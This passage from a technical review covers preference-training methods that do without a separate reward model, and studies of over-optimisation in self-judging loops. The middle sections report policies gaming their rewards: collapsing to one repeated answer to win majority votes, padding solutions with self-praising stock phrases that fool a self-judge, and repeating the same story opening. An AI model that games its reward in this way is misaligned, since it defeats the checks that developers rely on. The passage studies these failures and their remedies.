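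The 90% figure may overstate how much better SRPO's summaries were than human ones, because the evaluation had no correction for length. In both published XSum examples, the revised summary is nearly twice as long as the human one.

A second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. On the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, SRPO after one revision reached a 56% win rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the model. It led DPO and IPO by 6 points after that revision and by 4 points without it. Further revisions made the answers worse, so the steady improvement on XSum didn't carry over to these harder prompts.

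In direct comparisons, SRPO's first drafts beat IPO's 51.1% of the time and DPO's 53.7%. After each model had revised its answer once, these figures rose to 57.5% and 67.5%. Some of that increase probably occurred because the other models weren't trained to revise, so the comparison of first drafts is a better test of whether SRPO makes a model better at writing answers.

Most of SRPO's benefit on summaries came from the reviser loss. Training with that loss alone almost matched the best result, while the joint loss alone did noticeably worse. The part of the theory that connects the policy to the reviser therefore seems to have contributed little in practice.

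SRPO trains a model offline on one fixed set of human comparisons, and the weights stay the same from the first revision to the fifth. The experiments show that a model can learn to revise its answers without a separate reward model, but they don't include repeated rounds of training.

### Revising around a cycle

The closed form also predicts what a perfect reviser would do when preferences have no best answer. Take the earlier cycle, in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A two times in three. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of one-third whatever the draft, and set β to 0.1. The reviser then has these probabilities:

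| Draft | Revises to A | Revises to B | Revises to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 3% | 82% |
| B | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| C | 3% | 82% | 15% |

The most likely path runs from A to C to B and back to A. Judges prefer each new answer to the previous one 63% of the time on average, but the improvements don't accumulate. Starting from A, the answer after two revisions would beat the original draft only 43% of the time. With β at 0.01, the value used for summaries, each step is almost certain, so the third revision restores the original draft.

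Comparing each answer only with the previous one would not reveal this cycle, but comparing later revisions with the first draft, or with a fixed opponent as in the XSum experiment, would.

The policy that SRPO trains alongside the reviser behaves better than the reviser does. In this cycle all three drafts are equally easy to improve, so the policy stays at one-third each, which is also the equilibrium. If the reference model instead answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, with or without a draft, SRPO's formula keeps A at 80% but lowers B to 3% and raises C to 17%, because C beats A and B loses to it. SRPO therefore uses information that DPO lost in the same example, even though its reviser can keep cycling through the answers.

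Like a preference model, PIT's scorer reads both answers together, so it could represent this cycle too.

Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, prove that when preferences follow a single score, an ideal policy gains nothing from seeing an alternative answer, because the best reply is the same whatever the alternative. A real model can still gain from revising a draft. It writes one token at a time, so it can make an early mistake and build on it, and a revision gives it a second attempt. The gains from revision in these experiments are therefore not evidence that people's preferences contain cycles.

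During training, InSPO gives the model the other answer along with the prompt. The model learns to produce the preferred answer when given the dispreferred one, and to avoid the dispreferred answer when given the preferred one. At deployment it gets only the prompt. Adding this to DPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 16.3% to 23.9% for a Mistral model and from 32.6% to 35.3% for a Llama 3 model. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral gained 3.1 points and Llama 3 didn't improve. The proof covers only a policy that is given the other answer, so it doesn't explain these gains. The DPO models were also checkpoints released by another team, so differences in training may account for part of the improvement.

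### ARIES: training on the revisions

In each round of ARIES training, the model answers new prompts, revises each answer three times, and then trains on pairs made from the results. The training loss combines DPO, which improves the first draft, with a reviser loss that Zeng and colleagues derived in the same way as SRPO's.

Before the loop starts, the model learns both to answer and to revise from existing preference data, including 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The experiments started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and ran two rounds, with 5,000 and then 10,000 new prompts. The researchers tried two ways of choosing the pairs:

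- Rule-based selection always treats the final revision as the preferred answer and the first draft as the dispreferred one.
- The reward-model variant scores all four answers with an outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and pairs the best with the worst.

The rule needs no judge during the rounds because it is based on the assumption that revision helps. The table gives win rates for first drafts and for answers after three revisions. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are length-controlled.

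| Training | AlpacaEval, first draft | AlpacaEval, revised | Arena-Hard, first draft | Arena-Hard, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 17.9% | 18.3% | 16.5% | 12.6% |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 18.2% | 19.0% | 15.9% | 11.0% |
| Iterative DPO with the reward model, round 2 | 34.1% | 34.5% | 29.6% | 23.7% |
| ARIES before the rounds | 19.1% | 28.8% | 17.4% | 23.5% |
| ARIES with the rule, round 1 | 23.9% | 37.4% | 22.0% | 31.1% |
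| ARIES with the rule, round 2 | 28.4% | 41.3% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| ARIES with the reward model, round 1 | 32.7% | 50.2% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| ARIES with the reward model, round 2 | 45.0% | 62.3% | 38.0% | 50.3% |

With the rule, the AlpacaEval win rate of first drafts rose by 9.3 points over two rounds, while ordinary self-rewarding produced almost no gain in the same experiment. This comparison is some of the better evidence that a model can improve its own weights without a separate reward model. The model had, however, received outside information earlier, from the preference pairs used to train it to revise.

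However, the reward model raised the first-draft win rate by 25.9 points, nearly three times as much as the rule did. Iterative DPO with the reward model produced better first drafts but worse revised answers than ARIES with the rule.

Some revisions are no better than the draft, and the rule labels those pairs wrongly. A reward model can reject or reverse them. Under the rule, the benefit of revising fell between the first and second rounds, from 13.5 to 12.9 points on AlpacaEval and from 9.1 to 7.1 on Arena-Hard. Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline to noise in the selected data. With the reward model, the benefit on Arena-Hard grew from 5.6 to 12.3 points.

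The two variants differ more on maths problems. Two rounds with the rule raised first-draft accuracy on MATH from 38.3% to 39.5%, while two rounds with the reward model raised it to 48.7%. On GSM8K, the rule added 0.8 points and the reward model added 3.6. The rule's gains therefore appeared mostly in tests that a language model judges, as did the gains in many of the self-rewarding experiments.

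In further tests of the reward-model variant, the final first-draft win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 45.0% to 40.7% when the model wrote its answers independently instead of revising them. Revision thus produced more useful training pairs, but ARIES beat iterative DPO even without it. Removing the DPO part of the loss lowered the win rate to 38.3%, so training the model to revise doesn't fully replace training it directly on first drafts.

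Zeng and colleagues also replaced the SRPO-style loss with one based on the Bradley-Terry model and got about the same results. This suggests that the gains didn't come from avoiding the Bradley-Terry assumption. The experiment didn't test cyclic preferences, though, because the reward model's labels came from single scores. The Bradley-Terry loss could also represent a cycle, because it gives an answer a different score for each draft.

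### No direct comparison of PIT and SRPO

None of the papers on PIT, SRPO, ARIES and InSPO compares PIT with SRPO. The results for each can't show which is better, because their experiments used different base models, prompts and judges. PIT also used a separate model to revise answers from a policy trained with RLHF, while SRPO used one model to write and revise.

This leaves open whether PIT's scorer learns anything from the preference pairs that SRPO's loss misses. One likely advantage of PIT is that its scorer can grade revisions of the current policy's drafts. When Wang and colleagues trained their reviser only on drafts from the dataset, it barely improved the policy's answers. SRPO also trains only on drafts from the dataset, yet a model trained with it improved its own summaries several times in a row. The limitation may therefore depend on how far the policy's answers have moved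 from the dataset.

A fair test would train PIT and SRPO from the same checkpoint on the same human comparisons, then measure first drafts and revisions separately. It would also need a third run that applies SRPO's loss to new drafts and revisions labelled by PIT's scorer. If that run matched PIT, any advantage PIT had over SRPO would come from the scorer's labels on new answers, and reinforcement learning would be unnecessary. If SRPO matched both other runs using only the stored pairs, the separate reward model would add nothing for revision.

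## Experiments with long training: over-optimisation and collapse

Most of the loops described so far ran for only two or three rounds, and researchers often reported the best checkpoint. When training continues longer, a policy can learn to get a higher reward without giving better answers. This over-optimisation happens with separate reward models, with DPO, and when a policy judges itself.

Detecting over-optimisation requires comparing the reward used in training with a second measure that training doesn't optimise. In some experiments, the second measure is a larger "gold" model that stands in for human judges. Others use maths problems with known answers, where persuasive writing doesn't raise the score.

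### Retraining the reward model in every round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the RLHF loop four times in a row. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the "true" preferences. In each round, the gold model labelled 1,000 new pairs of the policy's answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint. They then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, both the reward model and the gold model scored the policy's answers to 2,000 other instructions.

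In the first round, the gold score fell sharply and became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. This is large even when spread over 256 tokens, the longest answer the policy could write, because it means each token is on average about twice as likely under the trained policy as under the starting one. With β at 0.0001, the KL penalty reduced the reward by only 0.02 at that divergence, so it did little to keep the policy close to its starting point.

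Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers reduced over-optimisation considerably. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, and the two models' average scores had moved closer together. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Average scores can also hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers, which influence the policy most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point, and they diverged fastest in the first round.

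The researchers also varied how each round used the results of earlier ones.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest pairs; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all pairs from all rounds | Using all pairs worked best |
| Reward function | Newest reward model; average score of all models; lowest score from any model; one model with averaged weights | Little difference between the newest model and the averages with 70-million-parameter reward models |
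| Starting policy | The original fine-tuned model; the latest policy; a mixture of earlier weights | Restarting from the original model was most reliable |

Using all pairs gave the fourth reward model about four times as much data as using only the newest, and Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage of using all pairs to the larger dataset. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest pairs alone, so older labels seem to help mainly by increasing the amount of data. With reward models of 160 million parameters, the average score and the lowest score both came close to the results from using all pairs.

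Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then their answers had become less varied, which left PPO fewer alternatives to learn from. Starting from a mixture of earlier weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most still didn't recover.

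Restarting the policy discards what it learned in the previous round, so any improvement carries over only through the preference data and the reward model. A loop without a reward model could work similarly by keeping every labelled pair and retraining the original policy on all of them. Wolf and colleagues didn't test this. Their models are also very small, and preferences based on the gold model's scores can't be cyclic.

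### DPO with a judge that stays the same

Direct training has a similar weakness, which Rafailov and others studied in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Raychev, Lile and Rafailov cite that paper among the evidence of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), then test how different judges affect online DPO.

The task was writing short stories. The gold model, based on Qwen3-32B, was trained on 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used it to relabel other pairs of stories and trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

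During policy training, the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. DPO used the pair unless the two verdicts cancelled out. A run lasted about 460 steps, with 192 prompts per step. The trained judges were in effect separate reward models, since they had learned from preference labels, while the untrained judges were ordinary language models with a grading prompt.

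The researchers computed Elo ratings from the gold model's comparisons of stories from different checkpoints. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The table shows the highest rating that a 4-billion-parameter policy reached with judges of the same size.

| Judge | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 476 | 961 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 542 | 803 |

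Training the judge raised the peak in both cases, but the policy trained with the reasoning judge later declined. Between steps 320 and 460, its gold rating fell from 803 to 501, while its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. At that gap in gold ratings, the gold model would pick the earlier policy's stories over the later ones about 85% of the time. The policy with the untrained reasoning judge was slightly ahead by step 460, but it had been well behind ten steps earlier, so the lead may be noise.

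Judges of every size were more accurate on the human-written stories when they wrote out their reasoning, but this usually made them worse for training policies. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy reached a higher peak with the verdict-only judge, and across all eight the peak was 126 points higher on average. From peak to final checkpoint, policies lost an average of 60 points with verdict-only judges and 130 with reasoning judges. One reasoning judge also produced a better policy partway through its own training, at 79.2% accuracy, than it did later, at 82.3%.

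A judge's accuracy on a fixed test can be misleading because DPO also depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong. Suppose two judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If the first makes its mistakes at random, many of the resulting updates will cancel out. If the second is wrong whenever a story has a surprise ending, every mistake pushes the policy towards surprise endings, so the policy's new stories will contain more of the cases the judge gets wrong. Raychev and colleagues show mathematically that equal error rates can produce different updates, but they didn't measure whether this caused the results.

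Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. In comparisons covering all the settings, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Reasoning judges improved less consistently with size, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, found that the reward model's size made little difference for summaries. Judging stories may be harder than judging summaries, or a small judge's weaknesses may matter more when the policy trains against it for longer.

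Larger policies reached higher peaks but sometimes declined sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses faster, which would be a concern for larger systems. However, each setting was run only once.

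A stronger KL penalty didn't help either. In separate runs with a verdict-only judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from below 400 to above 1,100. The stronger penalty seems mostly to have slowed useful learning, at least in these fairly short runs.

The gold ratings may be unreliable. The gold model gives only verdicts and belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges, so it could share preferences with the verdict-only judges. When a different, larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from policies trained with verdict-only judges 42 times, which is close to chance. At its peak, one such policy began 94% of its stories with the same line. The gold model was trained on pairs of human-written stories, and a judge that sees two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others open the same way.

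### Rewarding agreement among the policy's answers

A policy that supplies its own reward can collapse more completely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote. At each step the policy wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 maths problems, and the most common final answer to each problem became its label. They also trained the same model with the true answers as labels for comparison.

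They used three training sets and tested the policy on other competition problems. Accuracy roughly doubled at the peak with all three.

| Training set | Problems | Best result with majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | About equal to training with true answers |
| Past AIME competitions | 919 | About equal to training with true answers |
| DAPO | 17,398 | About 75% of the final performance with true answers |

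With DAPO, the most difficult of these sets, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training with true answers kept improving it gradually. At 16 problems per step, the policy had seen only about a third to a half of the dataset when accuracy peaked. With MATH, the collapse came after more than two passes through the data.

After the collapse, the policy wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Zhang and colleagues had warned of this shortcut, which works because an answer that is always repeated always wins the vote. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that hard problems cause collapse sooner because learning to solve them is more difficult than learning to give matching answers.

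They also trained the policy directly on test problems, without the answers, and accuracy didn't collapse. One of these tests had only 30 problems, so the policy soon settled on an answer to each. Once all 32 solutions to a problem agree, each gets a reward equal to the average, so the update is zero. A large training set keeps supplying problems on which the policy's answers still differ, and training on them rewards any habit that makes its answers more uniform.

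When the researchers used the original model's majority answers as labels throughout training, the policy remained stable and did about as well as it did with votes that changed during training. Much of the improvement may therefore not have needed a loop, since updating the labels with the improved policy added little benefit and created a risk of collapse.

### Asking the policy whether its answer is correct

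Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, based the reward on a written question instead of a vote. After the policy solved a problem, a judge read the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to "Yes", so a probability of 50% gave −0.69 and 99% gave −0.01. In the main experiment, the policy judged its own solutions using its latest weights.

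The policy started from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as fast as it did with true answers. Some of this gain probably came from learning the required format, because a solution counted only if its final answer was in a box. Still, the self-judgments clearly favoured solutions that matched the answer key.

When Rentschler and Roberts kept training well past this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward continued to rise. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or using empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers attribute this to the judge's tendency to agree with its input.

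Using a different model as the judge didn't reliably solve the problem. Accuracy still peaked and then began to decline when a fixed copy of SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 was the judge. A panel of the policy and three fixed models from other developers gave a smoother reward but led to the same late collapse. The policy learned to write in ways that most of the panel accepted.

Showing the judge the correct answers to a small share of the problems before asking the question was much more effective. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly with 1%, or about 75 of the GSM8K training problems.

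The logarithm in the reward may partly explain why so few answers were enough, though the researchers didn't test this. A judge that knows the correct answer might give a wrong solution only a 0.01% chance of "Yes", which makes the reward −9.2, compared with nearly 0 for a correct solution. A difference of 9.2 on 1% of the problems changes the average reward about as much as a difference of 0.09 on the rest. Empty phrases that raise the reward only slightly on most problems may therefore not make up for the loss on the checked ones.

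Self-judgment can also help when the correct answers are known. In another experiment, the policy answered questions about a given text and got a reward for matching the known answer. Some policies also got a reward based on their own judgment of whether the text supported the answer. This extra reward raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on FaithEval, which tests whether a model follows a text that contradicts common knowledge. Average accuracy on the kinds of questions used in training fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, largely because accuracy on one dataset, DROP, fell sharply.

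### Warning signs

The most direct warning of over-optimisation is a training reward that rises while an independent measure falls. Detecting this requires some outside labels, but not many. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with known answers, and found that performance on these problems identified a stopping point close to the best one for the other tests. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so the trainer needs new human comparisons or a second judge, which can have weaknesses of its own.

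Other signs can be detected without labels. When the majority-vote policy collapsed, its reward and its KL divergence from the original model jumped at the same time. A sudden jump in divergence is more informative than a high value, because the policies trained to write stories got better gold ratings when a weaker penalty let them move further from the reference model.

Reading the policy's output can also reveal trouble early. Signs include the same final answer to unrelated problems, a stock phrase praising the solution, and an opening line that appears in nearly every story, all of which are easy to count automatically. In the story experiment, such repetition occurred when the policy's gold rating was at its highest, so a trainer who watched only the ratings would have missed it.

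### Which remedies worked

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. It keeps the best policy but doesn't extend the improvement, and the right moment to stop varies with the policy, the judge and the training data. Shafayat and colleagues also delayed the collapse by training only on the easiest third of DAPO. The policy kept improving for three passes through these problems and reached about the same level as training with true answers on the full set. The researchers could select the easy problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the original model's solutions agreed most often.

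Fixed labels helped in one experiment, but a fixed judge failed in others. This is probably because a stored answer does not depend on what the policy writes. A fixed judge still evaluates each new solution, so the policy can learn to write solutions that mislead it. Two of the self-rewarding methods, CREAM and *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, also rely partly on an older version of the model.

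Fresh outside labels have the best record. Wolf and colleagues used them to repair the reward model in each round, and known answers for a few problems largely prevented collapse when a policy judged itself. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find the same pattern more widely in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. Reported improvements are strongest where a formal checker supplies the signal and weakest where a model relies on its own assessment.

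It is hard to say which type of loop lasts longer, because the reward-model loop got 1,000 new gold labels in every round, while the DPO runs relied on a fixed judge and the majority-vote runs used no outside labels. Pang and colleagues' DPO loop, whose labels came from known answers, also improved for four rounds, with shrinking gains. With reliable outside labels, both types of loop have levelled off instead of collapsing.

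Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Better, Faster* that repeated self-training can make a model worse on difficult tasks such as medical questions, even when it keeps only solutions with the correct final answer. Most of these solutions come from easy questions, and many of the solutions contain repetitive reasoning that the model learns to copy. In each round of fine-tuning, they restart from the base model and mix the selected solutions with the original training examples. Wolf's team also found restarting useful in RLHF.

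## What developers report about their own training

Most of the experiments so far used fairly small models, but several developers of much larger models have published accounts of their training. For maths and code, these developers reward answers that pass an automatic check. They differ more in how they judge answers that no program can check, such as essays or advice.

### Rubrics

Many of these recipes use a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training models to write research reports, turns a rubric into a reward like this:

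$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_{k}\, \mathrm{Judge}(r_{k}, y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_{k} > 0} w_{k}}$$

A language model scores how well the answer *y* meets each criterion *r_k* as 0, 0.5 or 1, and *w_k* is that criterion's weight. Suppose a report should explain the cause of a disease (weight 3) and cite recent studies (weight 2), and loses credit for unsupported claims (weight −1). A report that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and makes no unsupported claims scores 4/5, or 0.8. With unsupported claims, it would score 0.6.

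*DR Tulu* argues that concrete criteria reduce the influence of the judge's biases and make scores more consistent. Such criteria also help when a policy judges itself, because the rubric's text stays the same when the weights change, although the policy's interpretation of it can still drift.

### Kimi K2: a critic trained on checkable tasks

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, combined rubrics with self-judging to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model writes several answers to an open-ended prompt and then ranks them by comparing pairs. Moonshot had already trained the model to judge answers during supervised fine-tuning, using public and in-house preference datasets.

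The critic uses three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics describe the values Moonshot wants its assistant to have. Prescriptive rubrics are meant to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward. Moonshot's data team wrote the third kind for particular types of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the rest against its own preferences.

Moonshot keeps updating the critic during reinforcement learning with results from tasks that a program can check, so that the critic's standard doesn't drift. For example, the critic might score the more confident of two maths solutions higher when the other one is correct. The program's check exposes this error, so training can correct it. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to tasks that a program can't check, such as creative writing.

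Earlier experiments support this only in part. Rentschler and Roberts kept a self-judging policy stable by showing the judge a few known answers, but those answers were to the same kind of maths problem as the rest of the training. URPO's judge remained weak when trained without preference data. A checker can teach a critic to notice faulty reasoning, but the critic has to learn which of two poems is better from the preference data and the rubrics.

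Kimi K2's training loss also resembles one from the theory of self-play. For each sampled answer *y_i*, it is

$$\left(r(x,y_i) - \bar{r}(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2$$

where r̄ is the average reward of the answers to that prompt, π_old is the policy that wrote them, and τ limits how far the policy moves. If each answer's reward were its share of wins against the others, the average would be 1/2. Apart from a constant factor, this would then be the SPPO loss with η equal to 1/τ, which can handle cyclic preferences. But the description of the critic doesn't explain how its rankings become rewards, and a strict ranking of the answers can't contain a cycle.

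Kimi K2 is also not a clear case of training without a separate reward model. Moonshot trained another model to find factual claims that lack support in the text the policy was given, and used it as a reward model for faithfulness. Moonshot's report describes the policy as judging its own answers, but it also refers to a "critic model" that is updated during training, and doesn't specify whether the two always share weights. If they don't, the critic is a separate network trained partly on preferences.

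In July 2025, the finished model ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a public leaderboard, after more than 3,000 blind votes by users. Using human votes avoids the problem of language models favouring answers in their own style, but the votes reflect everything that went into the model, including its pre-training.

### DeepSeek-V4: one network that writes and judges

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 provided its own feedback on open-ended questions during training by judging answers several times and taking a vote. It scored 87.0 on RewardBench with a single judgment and 89.6 with a vote of six.

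In the technical report for the successor model, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), DeepSeek states that it trained V4 without scalar (single-number) reward models, which traditionally need extensive human annotation. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek uses rubrics to guide the preparation of training data and has a "generative reward model" evaluate the answers.

The policy itself acts as the judge, so despite its name, this judge isn't a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to write and to judge, much as in URPO. DeepSeek claims that the model's reasoning ability makes its scores more robust, and that this approach performs better while using "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

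The description leaves out much of what readers need to assess these claims, including the number of annotations, who wrote the rubrics, how training rewards a good judgment and which alternative the method outperformed. V4 is evidence that a very large model can learn open-ended tasks without a separate scorer, but because people still supplied some of the standard, it isn't evidence that a model can do so without outside preferences.

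### How DeepSeek merges its specialists

The policies that judge themselves are not the model that DeepSeek releases. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as maths, coding and following instructions, each with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. A single student model then learns from more than ten of these specialists through on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the specialists:

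$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the student, π_*Ei* is a specialist and *w_i* is that specialist's weight. Training corrects the student's own mistakes because the student writes the answers. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, since using only the token the student chose gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable.

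This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for its previous model. It needs no reward model of its own, but it is closely related to RLHF. With one specialist π_*E* as the teacher, the teacher's implicit reward is β log(π_*E*/π_ref). Putting this into the KL-penalised objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E\right)$$

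Distilling from the teacher is therefore the same as RLHF with the teacher's implicit reward. The student inherits the preferences that shaped the teacher, whether they came from people, a reward model or the teacher's own judgments.

### Command A: SRPO alongside a reward model

Cohere used SRPO at two points in training Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model from 2025. The same pipeline also relied heavily on a learned reward model.

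| Stage | Training | Source of the preference signal |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction model | Fine-tuning on examples, then SRPO | Mainly human ratings of paired answers |
| First six specialists, then merged | Fine-tuning on examples | No preference training |
| Second six specialists, then merged | Preference losses or reinforcement learning | Preference pairs, known answers and program tests |
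| Polishing, step 1 | Fine-tuning on the best of four answers | Reward model |
| Polishing, step 2 | SRPO | Reward model, plus checked answers |
| Polishing, step 3 | Reinforcement learning on new answers | Reward model |

Cohere merged the specialists by averaging their weights instead of distilling them. It then used the polishing stage to repair flaws from merging and bring the model closer to human preferences. It alternated between the last two steps until human ratings stopped improving, and found that this helped prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model.

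Cohere compared SRPO with DPO, IPO and SLiC, another loss for preference pairs, when training its initial instruction model, and found that SRPO did best across its tests. This supports SRPO for learning from a fixed set of pairs, but doesn't show that it can replace a reward model, because all four losses train the policy directly. During polishing, Cohere used the reward model to choose many of SRPO's training pairs, pairing the answers with the highest and lowest scores.

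The reward model was a conventional Bradley-Terry scorer. Cohere trained it first on about 4 million lower-quality examples, relabelled by a group of other reward models, and then on about 350,000 higher-quality ones. Cohere used each set only once because reward models memorised so much that their performance collapsed on a second pass. But a small reward model in the DP3O experiments couldn't memorise randomly flipped labels, so how readily reward models memorise may depend on their size or the kind of data.

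### NVIDIA's separate judge

NVIDIA also moved away from single-number scorers but kept the judge separate from the policy. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, much larger than the policy, on human preferences and synthetic safety examples. The judge reads a conversation with two possible replies and reasons about their strengths and weaknesses. It then scores each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and compares the two on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same Qwen3 model as its judge.

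NVIDIA trained the judge with reinforcement learning, subtracting one point of reward for each point of error in its two scores and its ranking, and 10 points for a badly formatted judgment. If the correct scores are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge gives scores of 4 and 3 with a ranking of 3, its reward is −2.

During policy training, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgments, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one only with its two neighbours, which took 16. An answer's reward was its average score from the two comparisons. The policy's reasoning grew longer during training, although the judge was given only the final answers. NVIDIA therefore added a bonus for answers and reasoning that were short compared with others for the same prompt, which cut the length by 30% without reducing accuracy.

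*Nemotron 3 Nano* justifies this kind of judge by citing research in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models and were harder to exploit. That is a reason to let the judge reason in text, and DeepSeek gives a similar one, but it isn't a reason to keep the judge separate. NVIDIA trained the policy to choose the best of several solutions, partly to make it a better judge, but still used the larger model to judge its answers. The difference in size may be the reason, since Song and colleagues found that an outside judge helps most when it is strong relative to the model it judges.

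Whether judges should reason in text isn't settled either. In Raychev and colleagues' story experiments, judges that did so were usually worse for training a policy, despite higher accuracy on a fixed test. NVIDIA reports that its judge improved steadily on such tests. But both kinds of judge in the story experiments read answers in pairs, so the results don't contradict the claim that a generative judge is better than a Bradley-Terry scorer.

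*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) keeps the separate judge, but NVIDIA trained a new version that reasons more briefly, which makes policy training faster. The judge now compares each of the policy's answers with one fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, and the reward is the judge's average score across several rubrics. Because this opponent is fixed, the reward can no longer represent a cycle of preferences among the policy's answers, as the circular comparisons in the earlier recipe could in principle.

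NVIDIA used this judge to train only one of several specialists for Nemotron 3.5 Super, then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, as in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Some test scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then fell, so NVIDIA put the domains that improved quickly into a first stage of 30 steps and concentrated on slower ones in a second stage of 40. The specialist trained on human preferences supplied the targets for 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second.

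### Why the recipes don't settle the question

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 show that a very large model trained partly with self-judging can be strong. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. Command A and the Nemotron models show that training with a separate scorer also works. Comparing the finished models doesn't show which approach was better, because they also differ in size, pre-training data and almost every later stage of training.

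Merging the specialists makes the judge's contribution even harder to identify, because a strong score for DeepSeek-V4 could come from any of more than ten of them. Many standard benchmarks also test maths, coding or factual knowledge, so a poor judge of essays might have little effect on those results.

To measure the judge's effect, a developer would have to change only the judge. The developers made comparisons like this for other parts of their training. Moonshot trained two small models, one with a change to its optimiser and one without, and NVIDIA compared two ways of ordering training problems. But their descriptions of the judges include no such test. DeepSeek could, for example, train one specialist three times with the same prompts and rubrics but a different judge each time: the current policy, a frozen copy of it, and a separately trained model.

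Published recipes are also a biased sample. Developers describe how they trained the models they chose to release, so a self-judging run that collapsed might never appear in a report. Outsiders can infer little from a released checkpoint about how much longer self-judging could have kept helping. For the most capable closed models, developers disclose so little about training that outsiders can't tell whether those developers use a separate reward model, self-judging or both.
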